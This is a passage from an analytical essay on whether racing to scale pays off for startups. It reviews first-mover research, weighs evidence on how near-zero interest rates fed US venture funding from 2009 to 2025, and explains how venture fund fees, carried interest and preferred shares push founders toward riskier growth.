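How far the result applies to internet startups depends mainly on how long they take to change their capacity. When the simulated delay was six months instead of a year, aggression paid in considerably faster markets. A software company that rents its computers can add or drop capacity sooner than a factory owner can, but office leases and thousands of new employees are harder to shed. The simulation also left out bankruptcy, so an aggressive firm could survive any loss before it became profitable. But Sterman and colleagues assumed that the pool of potential customers never grew and that a firm couldn't use spare capacity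 for its next product, and both assumptions counted against aggression.

Better forecasts would help, but they are hard to make. In an earlier experiment by Paich and Sterman (1993), people managing a simulated product kept failing to foresee the peak in sales, even after a lot of practice.

### What weakens a lead

A company's total number of users can exaggerate the strength of its network. Someone who needs a ride in Boston gets no benefit from drivers in Chicago. If a ride-hailing company has 1 million users spread evenly over 100 cities, it has 10,000 in each, and a rival with 20,000 users in one city has the larger network there. The rival needs only enough money to compete in that city. Airbnb's network is less local, because a host in Berlin wants guests from other places. That may be one reason Wimdu did not overtake it despite having offices across Europe.

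Local network effects also leave room for differences in taste. The economist J.-M. Dalle describes two opposing forces: variety among users keeps several technologies in use, while network effects push users towards the same one. When people care mainly about what their neighbours use, a technology that has lost most of the market can survive in a niche.

In Katz and Shapiro's formula, each person buys at most one product, but many people keep several apps for the same purpose. A driver can try a smaller ride-hailing network without giving up the larger one, so the smaller one only has to be worth the trouble of installing and checking its app. If most drivers use both, the two companies offer passengers nearly the same cars, and the larger one gets little protection from having signed those drivers up first.

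Rivals can also copy the product itself. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012), a handbook chapter by the business professors Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery, cites Mansfield's 1981 finding that imitators could duplicate a patented innovation for about 65 percent of what it had cost the pioneer, and that they copied 60 percent of such innovations within four years. Agarwal and Gort (2001), also cited in the chapter, found that the average gap between a major new product and its first competitor shrank from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. Imitation does more damage to a lead in technology than to one that comes from a network, because a rival that copies the product doesn't gain its users.

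Moving fast also means committing before the company has learned what customers want. In *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages* (1998), Lieberman and Montgomery warn that early entrants may acquire the "wrong" resources, which prove to be worth little as the market develops. In the two-firm example, suppose the product could take two forms, and the firm doesn't yet know which one will sell and which won't. If it spends its $1 billion now, it has an even chance of picking the wrong form and gaining nothing. On average, the spending then raises its chance of winning by only 10 points, worth $1 billion, so it just breaks even. If the firm waits until it knows, the delay might cut the benefit of spending from 20 points to 15, which is still worth $1.5 billion. Waiting is better here unless it would reduce the benefit by more than half.

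Hoffman's advice to launch early is a partial answer. A company can learn cheaply by releasing a crude product to a few thousand people, but hiring thousands of employees to sell it is harder to reverse. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*, going first is especially risky on digital platforms, because it is hard to predict what people will want from a new kind of platform and to change the platform after a wrong guess.

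### Evidence on first movers

Researchers have studied the first company to enter a market much more than the first to become large in it. In *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), Lieberman and Montgomery attributed the benefits of entering first to better technology, control of scarce resources, and the cost to buyers of switching to a rival. They added network effects ten years later. They also described how later entrants could benefit from the pioneer's spending, wait for uncertainty to clear, use newer technology, and exploit the pioneer's slowness to change.

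Studies usually find that early entrants have larger market shares. Lieberman and Montgomery report that, among money market funds, Makadok (1998) found an average share of 29.2 percent for the first entrant, 19.2 percent for the second and 5.7 percent for the third. But a company may enter early because it is capable, and it might have done well anyway. Many studies also used databases that included only surviving companies and relied on those companies to describe their own history, and in one widely used database 52 percent of businesses called themselves pioneers.

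Golder and Tellis (1993) used books and magazines written when each market was new for their paper *Pioneer Advantage*. In the 36 product categories they could study in detail, 47 percent of the true pioneers had failed. The pioneers' average market share was 10 percent, counting the failures as zero, and only 11 percent of pioneers still led their markets. Chux sold disposable nappies 11 years before Pampers did, and MITS sold personal computers six years before IBM.

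The results depend on how researchers define a market. Golder and Tellis count Xerox as a latecomer to copying machines because about 30 manufacturers were already in the business by 1959. Lieberman and Montgomery object that Xerox pioneered copying onto plain paper. Golder and Tellis had already answered this kind of objection by arguing that if markets can be defined narrowly enough, every leader counts as a pioneer.

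None of this refutes Hoffman, whose claim is about the first company to scale. Golder and Tellis also followed the companies with the largest market share during each product's early growth, which are much closer to first scalers. These early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers. Only 8 percent of them failed, their average share was 28 percent, and 53 percent still led their markets decades later. Golder and Tellis suggest that the early leaders succeeded because they saw an opportunity and committed large resources to it.

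This is encouraging for the doctrine, but it is weak evidence that spending heavily on growth pays. A company counts as an early leader only if its expansion worked, so the group leaves out companies that spent just as much and came second, or went bankrupt before the product caught on. The 8 percent failure rate therefore applies to companies that have already won the early race, and a founder deciding whether to enter it faces a higher risk. Most of the products were also ordinary consumer goods, such as cereal, tyres and detergent, which have little or no network effect.

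The evidence on pioneers in markets with network effects is mixed. Srinivasan and colleagues (2004), whom Lieberman and Montgomery cite, studied 45 office products and consumer durables and found that stronger network effects generally shortened a pioneer's survival. The effect was more favourable for large pioneers and for radically new or technologically advanced products. The result for large pioneers fits Hoffman's emphasis on scale, although other strengths may also have helped these companies survive.

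Market share is also an incomplete measure of success, because a company can buy share at a loss. Lieberman and Montgomery report that Boulding and Christen (2003) looked at profit instead and found that pioneers did better than followers for about 12 to 14 years and worse after that. The 2003 study used the database in which half of the businesses called themselves pioneers. Golder and Tellis suspect that many of these "pioneers" were early leaders, since the two groups have almost the same average market share. If they are right, the finding may apply more to first scalers than to first movers. An early lead would then be profitable for longer than the usual ten-year life of a venture fund, and a fund could sell its shares before the advantage ran out.

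## Whether near-zero interest rates raised venture funding

A company trying to reach scale before its rivals needs investors who can afford to lose a lot of money, and US startups found more of them in most years after 2008. According to PitchBook-NVCA (2019), a joint publication of the data firm PitchBook and the National Venture Capital Association, US venture investment rose from $26.6 billion in 2009 to $79.3 billion in 2015. In a newer series from PitchBook-NVCA (2026), it rose from $83.7 billion in 2016 to $358.6 billion in 2021.

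Here, investment means the money startups receive, and fundraising means the money limited partners commit to venture funds. The two can move in opposite directions because funds spend their money over several years and startups also sell shares to hedge funds, large companies and other investors besides venture funds. In 2025, investment rose by half while fundraising fell by a third, to $67 billion (NVCA, 2026).

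### What a distant profit is worth

An investor who wants 12 percent a year would pay about $322 million today for $1 billion to be received in ten years. If the investor settles for 8 percent, the price rises by 44 percent, to $463 million. The same change raises the price of $1 billion to be received in two years by less than 8 percent. Lower discount rates should therefore help startups more than established companies, and the youngest startups most.

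Lower interest rates make a startup's future value worth more today only if venture investors accept lower returns when the Federal Reserve cuts its rate, and it is uncertain how far they do. According to the OECD's *Leveraging venture capital for SMEs*, venture funds look for companies that could return 35 to 40 percent a year. A fund that has always asked for 40 percent may keep doing so whether safe bonds pay 5 percent or 1 percent. If it lowered its required return by the same four points, to 36 percent, the present value of $1 billion received in ten years would rise 34 percent, from about $35 million to $46 million.

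If investors expect a four-point rate cut to last only one of the ten years, the present value of the distant $1 billion rises by less than 4 percent. The rate changes that the economists Ma and Zimmermann (2023) studied in *Monetary Policy and Innovation* were temporary, and they give this as a reason to doubt that the cost of capital itself explains much. After 2008, investors had better grounds to expect low rates for years, so discounting may have had a larger effect than in earlier decades.

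### Pension funds that need a fixed return

Suppose a pension fund needs to earn 7 percent a year to pay the pensions it has promised. If bonds pay 5 percent and riskier assets are likely to return 9 percent, the fund can split its money equally between them. If bonds pay only 1 percent and the outlook for riskier assets stays the same, the fund needs to put three-quarters of its money into the riskier assets.

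Pension funds do seem to tend toward riskier assets when interest rates fall. *Interest Rates and Pension Fund Risk-Taking* (Konradt, 2025) uses the holdings of more than 100 large pension funds in several countries and estimates that a quarter-point fall in domestic interest rates is associated with a 0.51 percentage point rise in the share of risky assets. The response was strongest among underfunded pension funds and those with many members near or past retirement. *Global pension asset allocations and debt markets* (Ding, Fang and colleagues, 2026) also finds that pension funds move out of bonds when local government bonds pay less, especially when the fund has promised its members a fixed pension.

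Neither result is specific to venture capital. Risky assets also include listed shares and property, and Ding and colleagues found that the money went mainly into foreign assets and mutual funds. But venture capital is so small compared with the pension system that a tiny share of pension money would make a large difference to it. Ding and colleagues put the assets of US pension funds at $29.6 trillion in late 2025. A tenth of one percent of that is about $30 billion, nearly half of what US venture funds raised that year. The ten largest pension investors in US venture capital together held about $30 billion of it in early 2026, according to S&P Global's *US, Europe pensions increase venture capital mandates* (2026).

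In *Monetary Policy and Venture Capital Markets*, Bellavitis, Fisch and Vismara (2023) studied venture fundraising in 31 countries from 2004 to 2019 and found that it increased when interest rates became negative. They attribute this partly to investors leaving other assets and partly to psychological biases. Under prospect theory, for example, people take larger gambles to avoid a certain loss, and a negative interest rate makes a loss on cash certain. The Federal Reserve never set its rate below zero, so the effect may have been weaker or absent in the US.

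### Share prices and exits

Lower rates also tend to raise share prices, which can bring money into venture funds even if no investor changes strategy. A pension fund with $100 billion that keeps 1 percent in venture capital holds $1 billion of it. If a rising stock market lifts the pension fund's total to $120 billion, it can add $200 million to venture capital and stay at 1 percent. High share prices also let venture funds sell their companies for more, and limited partners can then put the proceeds into new funds.

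The best evidence for this channel comes from Israel. *Who is Shocking the Start-up Nation?* (Eshel and Ribon, 2025), work in progress at the Bank of Israel, compares monthly venture investment in Israeli startups from 2012 to 2024 with surprises in interest rate policy. It measures each surprise by how far one-year rates moved around the date of a central bank's decision. Venture investment fell after the Federal Reserve tightened but did not respond to the Bank of Israel's decisions, even though hiring and share prices in Israel's technology sector did.

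The Federal Reserve does not set its rate based on conditions for Israeli startups, so events in Israel are unlikely to have caused both the rate changes and the change in funding. Eshel and Ribon traced part of the effect to the Nasdaq, the US exchange where many technology companies list. US tightening had a smaller negative effect when they blocked that route in their model, and also when the Nasdaq rose at the same time.

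Investment in later rounds responded more strongly than investment in early ones. This fits poorly with the discounting argument, under which the youngest companies should gain or lose most, but it makes sense if investors are thinking about exits, because late-round companies are closer to them. The worldwide downturn of 2022 showed a similar pattern. According to the OECD, late-stage investment had already begun to fall by the middle of that year, when Series A investment peaked.

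Valuations in 2025 fit the discounting explanation better. As the Federal Reserve cut rates, the median valuation rose by 14 percent in a year in seed rounds, the earliest kind, and by 19 percent in Series A, but fell by 41 percent in Series C. These figures come from Carta's *Will falling interest rates spark another VC boom?*, which covers companies that use Carta's software to track their shares. However, Carta attributes much of the early-stage enthusiasm to AI, so lower rates may have contributed little to it.

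### What follows an unexpected change in rates

Central banks set rates in response to the economy, so simply comparing rates with venture funding cannot isolate the effect of rates. Ma and Zimmermann therefore used changes in the federal funds rate from 1969 to 2007 that economic conditions at the time did not explain. They tracked several kinds of spending on innovation over the few years after each change, with venture data starting in 1980.

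After an unexpected rise of one percentage point in interest rates, venture investment fell by as much as 25 percent over the following one to three years. Companies' research and development spending fell by only 1 to 3 percent. Early and late venture rounds both declined, and the Nasdaq index was about 8 percent lower for three to four years. Ma and Zimmermann warn that the venture estimate is imprecise because historical venture data are noisy. In slides for a later conference, they list as an open question why venture capital is so sensitive to monetary policy.

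The period they studied ends before the policy rate first came near zero, so applying the result to the years after 2008 is an extrapolation. It also assumes that rate cuts raise funding as much as rate rises reduce it. Ma and Zimmermann found roughly symmetric effects on innovation, but Eshel and Ribon, whose data cover the near-zero years, found that tightening has a stronger effect than easing. If this also holds outside Israel, a sharp fall in funding after a rate rise is a less reliable guide to how much the earlier low rates had added.

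Evidence from Norway suggests that the supply of money matters as well as customers' demand. Datsenko and Holm (2026), in *Monetary transmission to firm-level research and development*, combined Norway's survey of research spending with other official records for 2001 to 2018. Tighter monetary policy cut research spending most in fast-growing companies that had recently sold shares. Most startups in the US boom would fit that description, though Datsenko and Holm measured research spending, not venture funding.

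### More money, higher prices

Extra money for venture funds can raise the price of shares in existing startups rather than produce more startups. Paul Gompers and Josh Lerner tested this in *Money chasing deals?* (2000), using more than 4,000 venture investments from 1987 to 1995. They found that doubling the money flowing into venture funds raised the valuations of new investments by 7 to 21 percent. The higher valuations seemed unrelated to how well the companies later did, which suggests that funds were competing for a limited number of attractive companies.

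An inflow of money into venture capital raises startup valuations, so founders get more cash for the same shares. This makes it cheaper to blitzscale, whether or not a company's prospects have improved.

Low interest rates are only one possible cause of surges in venture funding. Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2021) conclude in their research review, *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing*, that these surges are related to business cycles and the stock market but also distinct from them. Excitement about a new technology can start a boom, and rising prices can then draw in investors who see others getting rich.

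The law professor Allen (2025) argues in *Interest Rates, Venture Capital, and Financial Stability* that both low interest rates and investors' excitement contributed to the rise in venture funding. In Allen's account, years of cheap money from 2009 to 2021 led investors to seek higher returns, and some of the money went to venture funds. Fear of missing out then helped turn a steady rise into a bubble. The funds used part of the money to build up the cryptocurrency industry, which had its own bubble.

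Much of the remaining venture funding sat in startups' accounts at Silicon Valley Bank, which had put a large part of its deposits into long-term bonds. When the Federal Reserve raised rates in 2022, those bonds lost value, and startups that could no longer raise money easily began to draw down their deposits. In March 2023, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank failed.

Allen shows how low rates could have led to the boom and then to trouble at a bank, but we cannot estimate from a narrative like this how large the boom would have been at higher rates. Allen also includes useful testimony from the industry. At the end of 2022, PitchBook and NVCA wrote that low rates had helped attract large investors to venture capital, and that rising rates would probably lead them to move some of their money elsewhere.

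### Growth while rates were rising

The years from 2015 to 2018 are a serious problem for the view that near-zero rates drove the boom. The table compares PitchBook-NVCA figures for US venture investment with the upper limit of the Federal Reserve's target range at the end of each year.

| Year | Policy rate (percent) | Investment ($ billion) | Estimated deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.75 | 83.7 | 11,338 |
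| 2017 | 1.50 | 93.7 | 12,124 |
| 2018 | 2.50 | 149.7 | 12,943 |
| 2019 | 1.75 | 156.3 | 14,023 |
| 2020 | 0.25 | 176.1 | 14,221 |
| 2021 | 0.25 | 358.6 | 19,699 |
| 2022 | 4.50 | 236.6 | 18,303 |
| 2023 | 5.50 | 166.2 | 15,475 |
| 2024 | 4.50 | 215.2 | 15,407 |
| 2025 | 3.75 | 319.2 | 16,348 |

The Federal Reserve raised its rate seven times in 2017 and 2018, and venture investment grew by 79 percent. The number of very large deals grew fastest. According to PitchBook, the number of megadeals rose by 91 percent in 2018.

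The first near-zero period is no better evidence that low rates raised venture funding. The policy rate stayed near zero from 2009 through 2013, yet investment in 2013 was $45.3 billion in the older PitchBook-NVCA series, only 23 percent above 2008. Investment then rose 53 percent in 2014, although the policy rate did not change.

Defenders of the interest rate explanation have several replies. Venture funds that had raised money in 2014 and 2015 were still spending it in 2018. The Federal Reserve raised rates slowly and with plenty of warning, whereas Ma and Zimmermann estimated the effects of unexpected changes. The policy rate minus inflation of about 2 percent was still close to zero at the end of 2018. Technology shares also rose for most of those years, which in Israel was enough to weaken the effect of US tightening.

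These points are reasonable and together could explain why funding did not fall, but they explain less well why it grew so much. They also change the claim by making funding depend on expectations, inflation and share prices as well as the policy rate. The policy rate alone was a poor predictor of venture funding for most of the decade after 2008.

### Zero rates abroad

Other countries had even lower rates without a venture boom on the American scale. Japan's policy rate was at or near zero for most of the time after 1999. The European Central Bank kept its deposit rate below zero from 2014 to 2022, but *Exploring the investor landscape for venture capital* (Banu, Derin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the venture funds active in the EU between 2015 and 2025 had a total size of about €150 billion, compared with about €930 billion in the US. The US funds also invested about six times as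 much.

Banu and colleagues do not discuss interest rates, but they describe differences between the EU and the US that could have kept cheap money from reaching European startups. Government bodies made up about a third of the limited partners in the EU and 4 percent in the US, where pension funds and foundations dominated. US regulators had relaxed the rules on pension funds' investments in the 1970s, and a 1996 law made it easier for private startups and funds to raise capital. European rules still restrict workplace pension funds' investments in venture capital, which limits how far their managers can turn to it for higher returns when bonds pay little.

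Differences in the size of the two markets are also weak evidence about the effect of a change in rates, because a small industry can grow quickly and remain small. Bellavitis and colleagues found that fundraising did increase when rates went negative. Some of the money may also have gone abroad. Ding and colleagues found that pension funds in advanced economies shift strongly towards foreign assets when domestic yields fall, and about 30 percent of EU investors' commitments to venture funds go to funds outside the EU. Low rates in the euro area and Japan may therefore have helped to fund American startups, though nobody seems to have measured how much.

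The foreign cases therefore show that zero rates are not enough to produce a boom. Low rates may still enlarge a boom where large investors are free to take part and there are many startups to invest in.

### Cheaper experiments

Technology was also making startups cheaper to found. Until 2006, a new internet company usually had to buy servers before it knew whether anyone wanted its product. That year Amazon began renting computing power by the hour, so founders could test an idea for much less money and pay for more capacity only if customers came.

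*Cost of experimentation and the evolution of venture capital* (2018), by Michael Ewens, Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf, compares the kinds of startup that benefited most from rented computing with those that benefited less, before and after Amazon launched its cloud computing service. In the industries that benefited most, investors began to make small first investments in more startups, supervised them less closely, and were quicker to abandon disappointing ones.

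Amazon launched its cloud computing services less than three years before the first near-zero rates, so a simple graph of venture funding cannot separate the effects of the two. Comparing industries helps because a cut in the policy rate reaches all of them, while cheap computing helps some much more than others. A difference in funding that opened up between industries after 2006 is therefore more likely to come from cheap computing than from low rates. This comparison does not show how much low rates added to funding across all industries.

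Cheap computing should have increased the number of deals more than their size, and at first the number did grow faster. In the older PitchBook-NVCA series, the number of deals rose from 4,434 in 2009 to 10,463 in 2015, while the average deal grew only from $6.0 million to $7.6 million. Some of the increase in deal count may reflect better records of small deals.

From 2016 to 2021, by contrast, the number of deals rose by 74 percent and the average deal grew from $7.4 million to $18.2 million. Cheaper servers do not explain why companies that had already tested their products wanted, or could get, so much more money. Low rates are a more plausible cause, along with high share prices and the belief that the first company to reach scale would win its market.

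### The fall after 2021

If low interest rates raised venture funding, funding should have fallen when rates rose. The Federal Reserve raised its policy rate by 5.25 percentage points between March 2022 and July 2023. US venture investment fell by 54 percent from 2021 to 2023. OECD figures show that worldwide investment fell by 19 percent in 2022 and by another 34 percent in 2023. Ma and Zimmermann note that the US decline reached every major industry, not only speculative ones such as cryptocurrency, which suggests a common cause.

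Higher interest rates may not have been the only cause of the fall in venture funding after 2021. Technology shares fell in 2022 partly because rates rose and partly because the pandemic's boost to online business was fading. Many investors already thought startups were overvalued in 2021, and prices that are too high can fall without a rate increase. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank then disrupted startup finance in 2023. The timing is good evidence that the funding of 2021 depended on conditions that ended in 2022, but because those conditions changed together, it doesn't show how much of the funding was due to low interest rates.

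In 2023, with the policy rate above 5 percent, startup funding fell only to $166.2 billion, slightly more than in 2019. After adjusting for a rise of about 19 percent in consumer prices, investment was roughly a tenth lower than in 2019, and the 2023 total included Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI. Even so, the highest policy rate in two decades undid the surge of 2020 and 2021 but left most of the previous decade's growth in place.

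Venture fundraising took longer to adjust. It fell by a further 34 percent in 2025, although the Federal Reserve had been cutting rates since September 2024. A plausible reason, given by NVCA, is that from 2022 to 2024 limited partners received $322 billion less from venture funds than they paid in, because few companies were listing or finding buyers. Investors still waiting for their money have less to commit to new funds, whatever the policy rate. Rate rises may have started this shortage by making exits harder, but it continued after the cuts began.

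### How much of the boom rates explain

As a rough check based on Ma and Zimmermann's estimate, the table compares actual venture investment with what would be expected if each percentage-point rise in the policy rate cut investment by 25 percent and each one-point fall reversed that. It uses the year-end rates and investment totals given above.

| Period | Change in policy rate (points) | Implied change in investment | Actual change |
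|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2018 | +1.75 | −40% | +79% |
| 2019 to 2021 | −1.50 | +54% | +129% |
| 2021 to 2023 | +5.25 | −78% | −54% |
| 2023 to 2025 | −1.75 | +65% | +92% |

This estimate treats every change in the rate as a surprise, although many were expected, and it relies on the largest effect in an imprecise set of results. It also leaves out the Federal Reserve's bond purchases and the government's pandemic spending, which both gave investors more money in 2020 and 2021.

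By this calculation, the cut in the policy rate accounts for about two-fifths of the increase in venture funding from 2019 to 2021. The share would be lower if the true effect of rates were smaller than assumed, and higher if the calculation included the bond purchases. Fundraising was also unusually high in this period. NVCA reports that US venture funds raised $485 billion from 2020 to 2022, or about $162 billion a year, compared with between $44.2 billion and $69.9 billion a year from 2017 to 2019. It calls 2017 to 2019 "pre-ZIRP", although the technology industry usually counts those years as part of the ZIRP era.

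The match between interest rates and venture funding from 2023 to 2025 is less impressive than it looks, because AI companies received nearly two-thirds of the money in 2025. Investment in the first half of 2026 then exceeded the total for all of 2025. At that time, Chambless (2026), in *Record venture volumes are masking ongoing liquidity challenges for many startups*, expected ten-year US government bonds to keep yielding more than 4 percent. Investors evidently do not need near-zero rates if they have a strong enough reason to buy.

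For the growth before 2020, the calculation gets even the direction wrong. Low rates may still have helped by moving pension money into riskier assets and keeping share prices high, but cheaper computing and the freedom of US institutions to invest probably mattered at least as much. Near-zero rates were most likely a major cause of the two-year surge that ended in 2021 and a smaller cause of the previous decade's growth, though nobody has measured the smaller effect well.

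## How venture funds gain from speed and size

Pension funds and endowments gave venture funds more money after 2008, partly because bonds paid so little. Fund managers could have spread the money over more companies and let each grow at its own pace. They had reason not to, because a fund needs a few very large successes to meet its target and managers earn more from large funds than from small ones.

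### The companies a fund needs

A $500 million fund that aims to triple its money must return $1.5 billion. Its stake in each company shrinks as the company sells new shares in later rounds. If the fund holds 15 percent of each company at exit, the companies must sell or list for a total of $10 billion. A $300 million sale would make a company's founders rich, but the fund would receive $45 million, or 9 percent of what it raised. To reach its target, the fund would need about 33 such sales or one company worth $10 billion.

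The law professors Broughman and Wansley (2023) write in *Risk-Seeking Governance* that a fund's success depends on one or two companies that return at least ten times the sum invested. The best funds have a higher proportion of failures than ordinary funds, along with bigger successes. A fund can lose only what it put into a company, while its possible gain has no fixed limit. The venture firm Benchmark put $12 million into Uber's Series A and made $5.8 billion, according to Fortune (2023). Benchmark could have lost $12 million on each of more than 400 other companies and still made a profit.

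Returns also vary widely between venture firms. In a podcast reported by the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (Dong Jing, 2026), Aram Verdiyan of Accolade Partners, which invests in venture funds, described a study of 3,000 US venture firms. Tripling investors' money is a common goal, but only 20 of the firms had done it repeatedly, after fees, over two decades. The average fund of the past ten years had returned between one and two times what investors paid in.

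Managers also want their investments to succeed early. A fund that triples its money in five years earns about 25 percent a year, while one that takes ten years earns about 12 percent. A company that grows slowly and profitably may suit its founder but add little to the fund's returns.

### Why a founder may want less risk

Suppose a company receives a $300 million acquisition offer. If it refuses and expands as fast as it can, it has a 10 percent chance of becoming worth $5 billion and a 90 percent chance of becoming worthless. A founder who owns 15 percent can have $45 million now or a 10 percent chance of $750 million. The gamble is worth $75 million on average, but most people with no other fortune would take the $45 million.

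A fund with ten such companies, and 15 percent of each, would collect $450 million if all ten sold, which is less than it raised. If all ten refused to sell, it would receive $750 million on average. The chance that none of them would succeed is still 35 percent, but limited partners usually hold many funds and can spread that risk further. This helps less when companies fail for the same reason, as many did when funding became scarce in 2022.

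Institutional Investor's *The Beach Money Threat to Venture Capital* describes Wansley's research on founders who accept a safe acquisition offer against their investors' wishes. These disputes rarely become public, because venture firms would rather call the sale a success. Investors can make such sales less likely by buying some of a founder's shares early, since a founder who already has a few million dollars can more easily refuse an offer. But *Beach Money Exits* notes that when founders sell more of their shares, later investors worry more about how hard those founders will keep working.

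Broughman and Wansley see this as part of an unwritten bargain. Founders agree to pursue riskier strategies, such as blitzscaling, and in return investors let them sell shares early, keep them in their jobs when the company struggles, and arrange a soft landing if it fails. The bargain would explain why investors have become less willing to replace founders. It would also fit the rise in the share of venture-backed companies that go public with extra votes for founders, from under 10 percent in the 1990s and 2000s to around 30 percent more recently.

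Competition could explain much of this too. When many funds want the same promising company, its founder can demand control without agreeing to take more risk. Broughman and Wansley accept that competition played a part but doubt that it explains everything. Their theory fits the facts, but we can't tell from it how many founders would have grown their companies more slowly if their investors had let them, since some founders want to grow fast without being persuaded.

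### What preferred shares do

Venture funds normally buy preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back before holders of common shares, mostly founders and employees, receive anything. Suppose investors pay $100 million for 40 percent of a company. If it sells for $100 million, they take everything. If it sells for $150 million, they take $100 million, and the other shareholders get $50 million even though they own 60 percent of the company. A 40 percent share of the price is worth more than the investors' $100 million only if the company sells for more than $250 million.

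This protects investors well when a company sells for a low price. In a 2017 version of their study of unicorns, Gornall and Strebulaev calculated that if a typical unicorn sold for half of its last valuation, the newest investors would recover their whole investment. At a tenth of the valuation, they would still recover more than two-thirds of their investment on average.

On its own, the guarantee that comes with preferred shares should make investors more willing to accept a modest sale, but it makes founders less willing. A founder who would get nothing from a $100 million sale has nothing to lose by gambling on a larger one. The traditional explanation for preferred shares is that only founders who believe in their company will accept such terms. Broughman and Wansley think the terms also serve to make cautious founders take more risk.

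Managers have a similar incentive. They usually keep about 20 percent of a fund's profit, known as carried interest, and receive none of it unless the fund returns more than its investors committed. In the example above, selling all ten companies for $300 million each would bring in $450 million and no carried interest. If each company had only a 5 percent chance of reaching $5 billion, refusing every offer would bring the fund $375 million on average, less than selling. But the chance of at least one success would be 40 percent, and a single success would earn the managers $50 million. Managers can therefore gain from a gamble that costs their investors money on average, although a manager who takes too many of these will struggle to raise another fund.

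### Fees and the size of the fund

Managers also collect an annual fee, commonly about 2 percent of the money investors have committed. Over ten years, this comes to $100 million on a $500 million fund and $1 billion on a $5 billion fund. Many funds lower the fee in later years, so the totals are often smaller. Fees leave less to invest. If the $500 million fund can put only $400 million into companies, it must make 3.75 times that sum to return $1.5 billion.

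The table compares a small fund that does very well with a large one that does poorly.

| | $500 million fund, returns 3 times | $5 billion fund, returns 1.2 times |
|---|---|---|
| Proceeds | $1.5 billion | $6 billion |
| Fees over ten years | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Carried interest | $200 million | $200 million |
| Managers' total | $300 million | $1.2 billion |
| Limited partners receive per $1 committed | $2.60 | $1.16 |

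The managers of the large fund earn four times as much, before paying their staff, while its limited partners earn less than 2 percent a year over a decade. This can influence managers even when they act in good faith. It is very profitable for a successful firm to accept when investors offer it more money than it asked for.

A fund's size affects which companies its managers look for. Managers of a fund ten times larger rarely have time to oversee ten times as many startups, so they make larger investments instead. A manager with $5 billion to invest wants companies that can use $100 million or more at once, and a company willing to spend ahead of its revenue can use far more than one that funds its growth from profits. Large funds are therefore natural suppliers of what Hoffman called blitzcapital. They also need larger successes. A $5 billion fund that owns 15 percent of each company would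 need exits worth a total of $100 billion to triple its money.

### Valuations before the exit

Venture managers typically start raising their next fund after three or four years, when most of their companies are years from an exit. Limited partners have received little cash by then, so they must judge the managers partly on the estimated value of those companies.

Those estimates can rise quickly. Suppose a fund pays $10 million for 10 percent of a company, and two years later a new investor pays $50 million for 5 percent of it. That price values the company at $1 billion. The first fund now owns 9.5 percent, which it can report as worth $95 million, though it has received no cash. A startup that grows fast enough to attract a large new round helps its earlier investors raise money even if it never makes a profit.

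Several large limited partners told Gornall and Strebulaev that many venture funds value their holdings at the price of the latest round. That price is often too high for older shares, which lack the newest investors' protections. In their published study, Gornall and Strebulaev found that common shares were overvalued by 56 percent on average, and that 65 of the 135 unicorns were worth less than $1 billion when each class of share was valued separately.

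The overstatement varied widely. In the 2017 version, it was only 12 percent for Uber, whose latest investors had few special rights. Square's $6 billion valuation of October 2014 was 171 percent above a fair value of $2.2 billion. Square had promised its Series E investors $18.56 worth of shares for each $15.46 share if it went public. Many employees held options to buy common shares at $9.11. By a popular rule of thumb, each option was worth $6.34, about the difference between $15.46 and $9.11. Gornall and Strebulaev calculated that it was worth $2.85. At the listing price of $9.00, exercising the option would have lost money, though the shares rose above $9.11 on the first day.

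A company's reported valuation can even rise while its fair value falls. SpaceX raised money in August 2008, during the financial crisis and after several failed launches, by promising the new investors twice their money back. Its reported valuation rose by 36 percent, but Gornall and Strebulaev estimate that its fair value had fallen by 67 percent. They don't accuse SpaceX of manipulation, since a company in trouble may have to offer generous terms to raise any money.

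Experienced limited partners know that these numbers are unreliable. In one survey of venture investors, 91 percent said that unicorns were overvalued. Limited partners also eventually react when funds return little cash. After 2022, exits became scarce and they committed less to new funds. But by then, managers who had raised large funds on the valuations of 2021 were entitled to years of fees.

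### Who can sell early

An early investor can also turn a high valuation into cash by selling its shares. Wansley and Weinstein (2023), in *Venture Predation*, argue that investors and founders can profit from years of losses that the company never earns back, as long as they persuade the next buyers that it might. Uber lost at least $3 billion in each of the three years before it listed in 2019. It first reported a profit in the second quarter of 2023, long after Benchmark had made its gain.

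Benchmark invested in Uber in 2011 and waited eight years for the listing, far longer than most people hold a listed share, so it would be odd to call its gain short-term. The gain came early only in the sense that it didn't depend on whether Uber would eventually make money. The buyers in 2019 could read about the losses in Uber's own filing. If buyers judge a company's prospects well, an early seller receives a fair price for a risky asset. The harm that Wansley and Weinstein describe therefore requires buyers who are too optimistic.

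Founders can be paid sooner than their investors. If a new investor buys some of the founders' shares during a private round, the founders receive cash before the company has published any accounts. O'Reilly (2024), in *AI Has an Uber Problem*, compares this to letting people who bet on a horse race collect their money at the first turn. Selling a few shares is also prudent for a founder whose wealth is all in one company. The incentive becomes worrying when founders can sell enough to be rich whatever happens to the company.

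Limited partners gain the least from a quick rise in valuations, because they pay fees from the first year and usually have to wait for exits. The accusation of seeking short-term gain therefore applies best to managers' fees and early sales, and poorly to the pension funds whose money made the large rounds possible.

### How private rounds grew so large

In 2003, a startup's first funding round could be small. In *VC didn't use to work like this*, Dash (2026) recalls that his startup raised $600,000, about as much as its revenue that year, and that the technology press treated this as news. At the time, a company that needed hundreds of millions of dollars normally had to list on a stock exchange.

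Until 1996, a startup selling shares privately had to follow the securities rules of every state where one of its investors lived. A venture fund with more than 100 investors had to register and disclose its holdings, much as a mutual fund does. The National Securities Markets Improvement Act of 1996 exempted most private share sales from the state rules. It also let funds take any number of investors without registering, provided that all of them were wealthy individuals or large institutions. A separate rule still required registration at 500 owners, and the JOBS Act of 2012 raised that threshold to 2,000.

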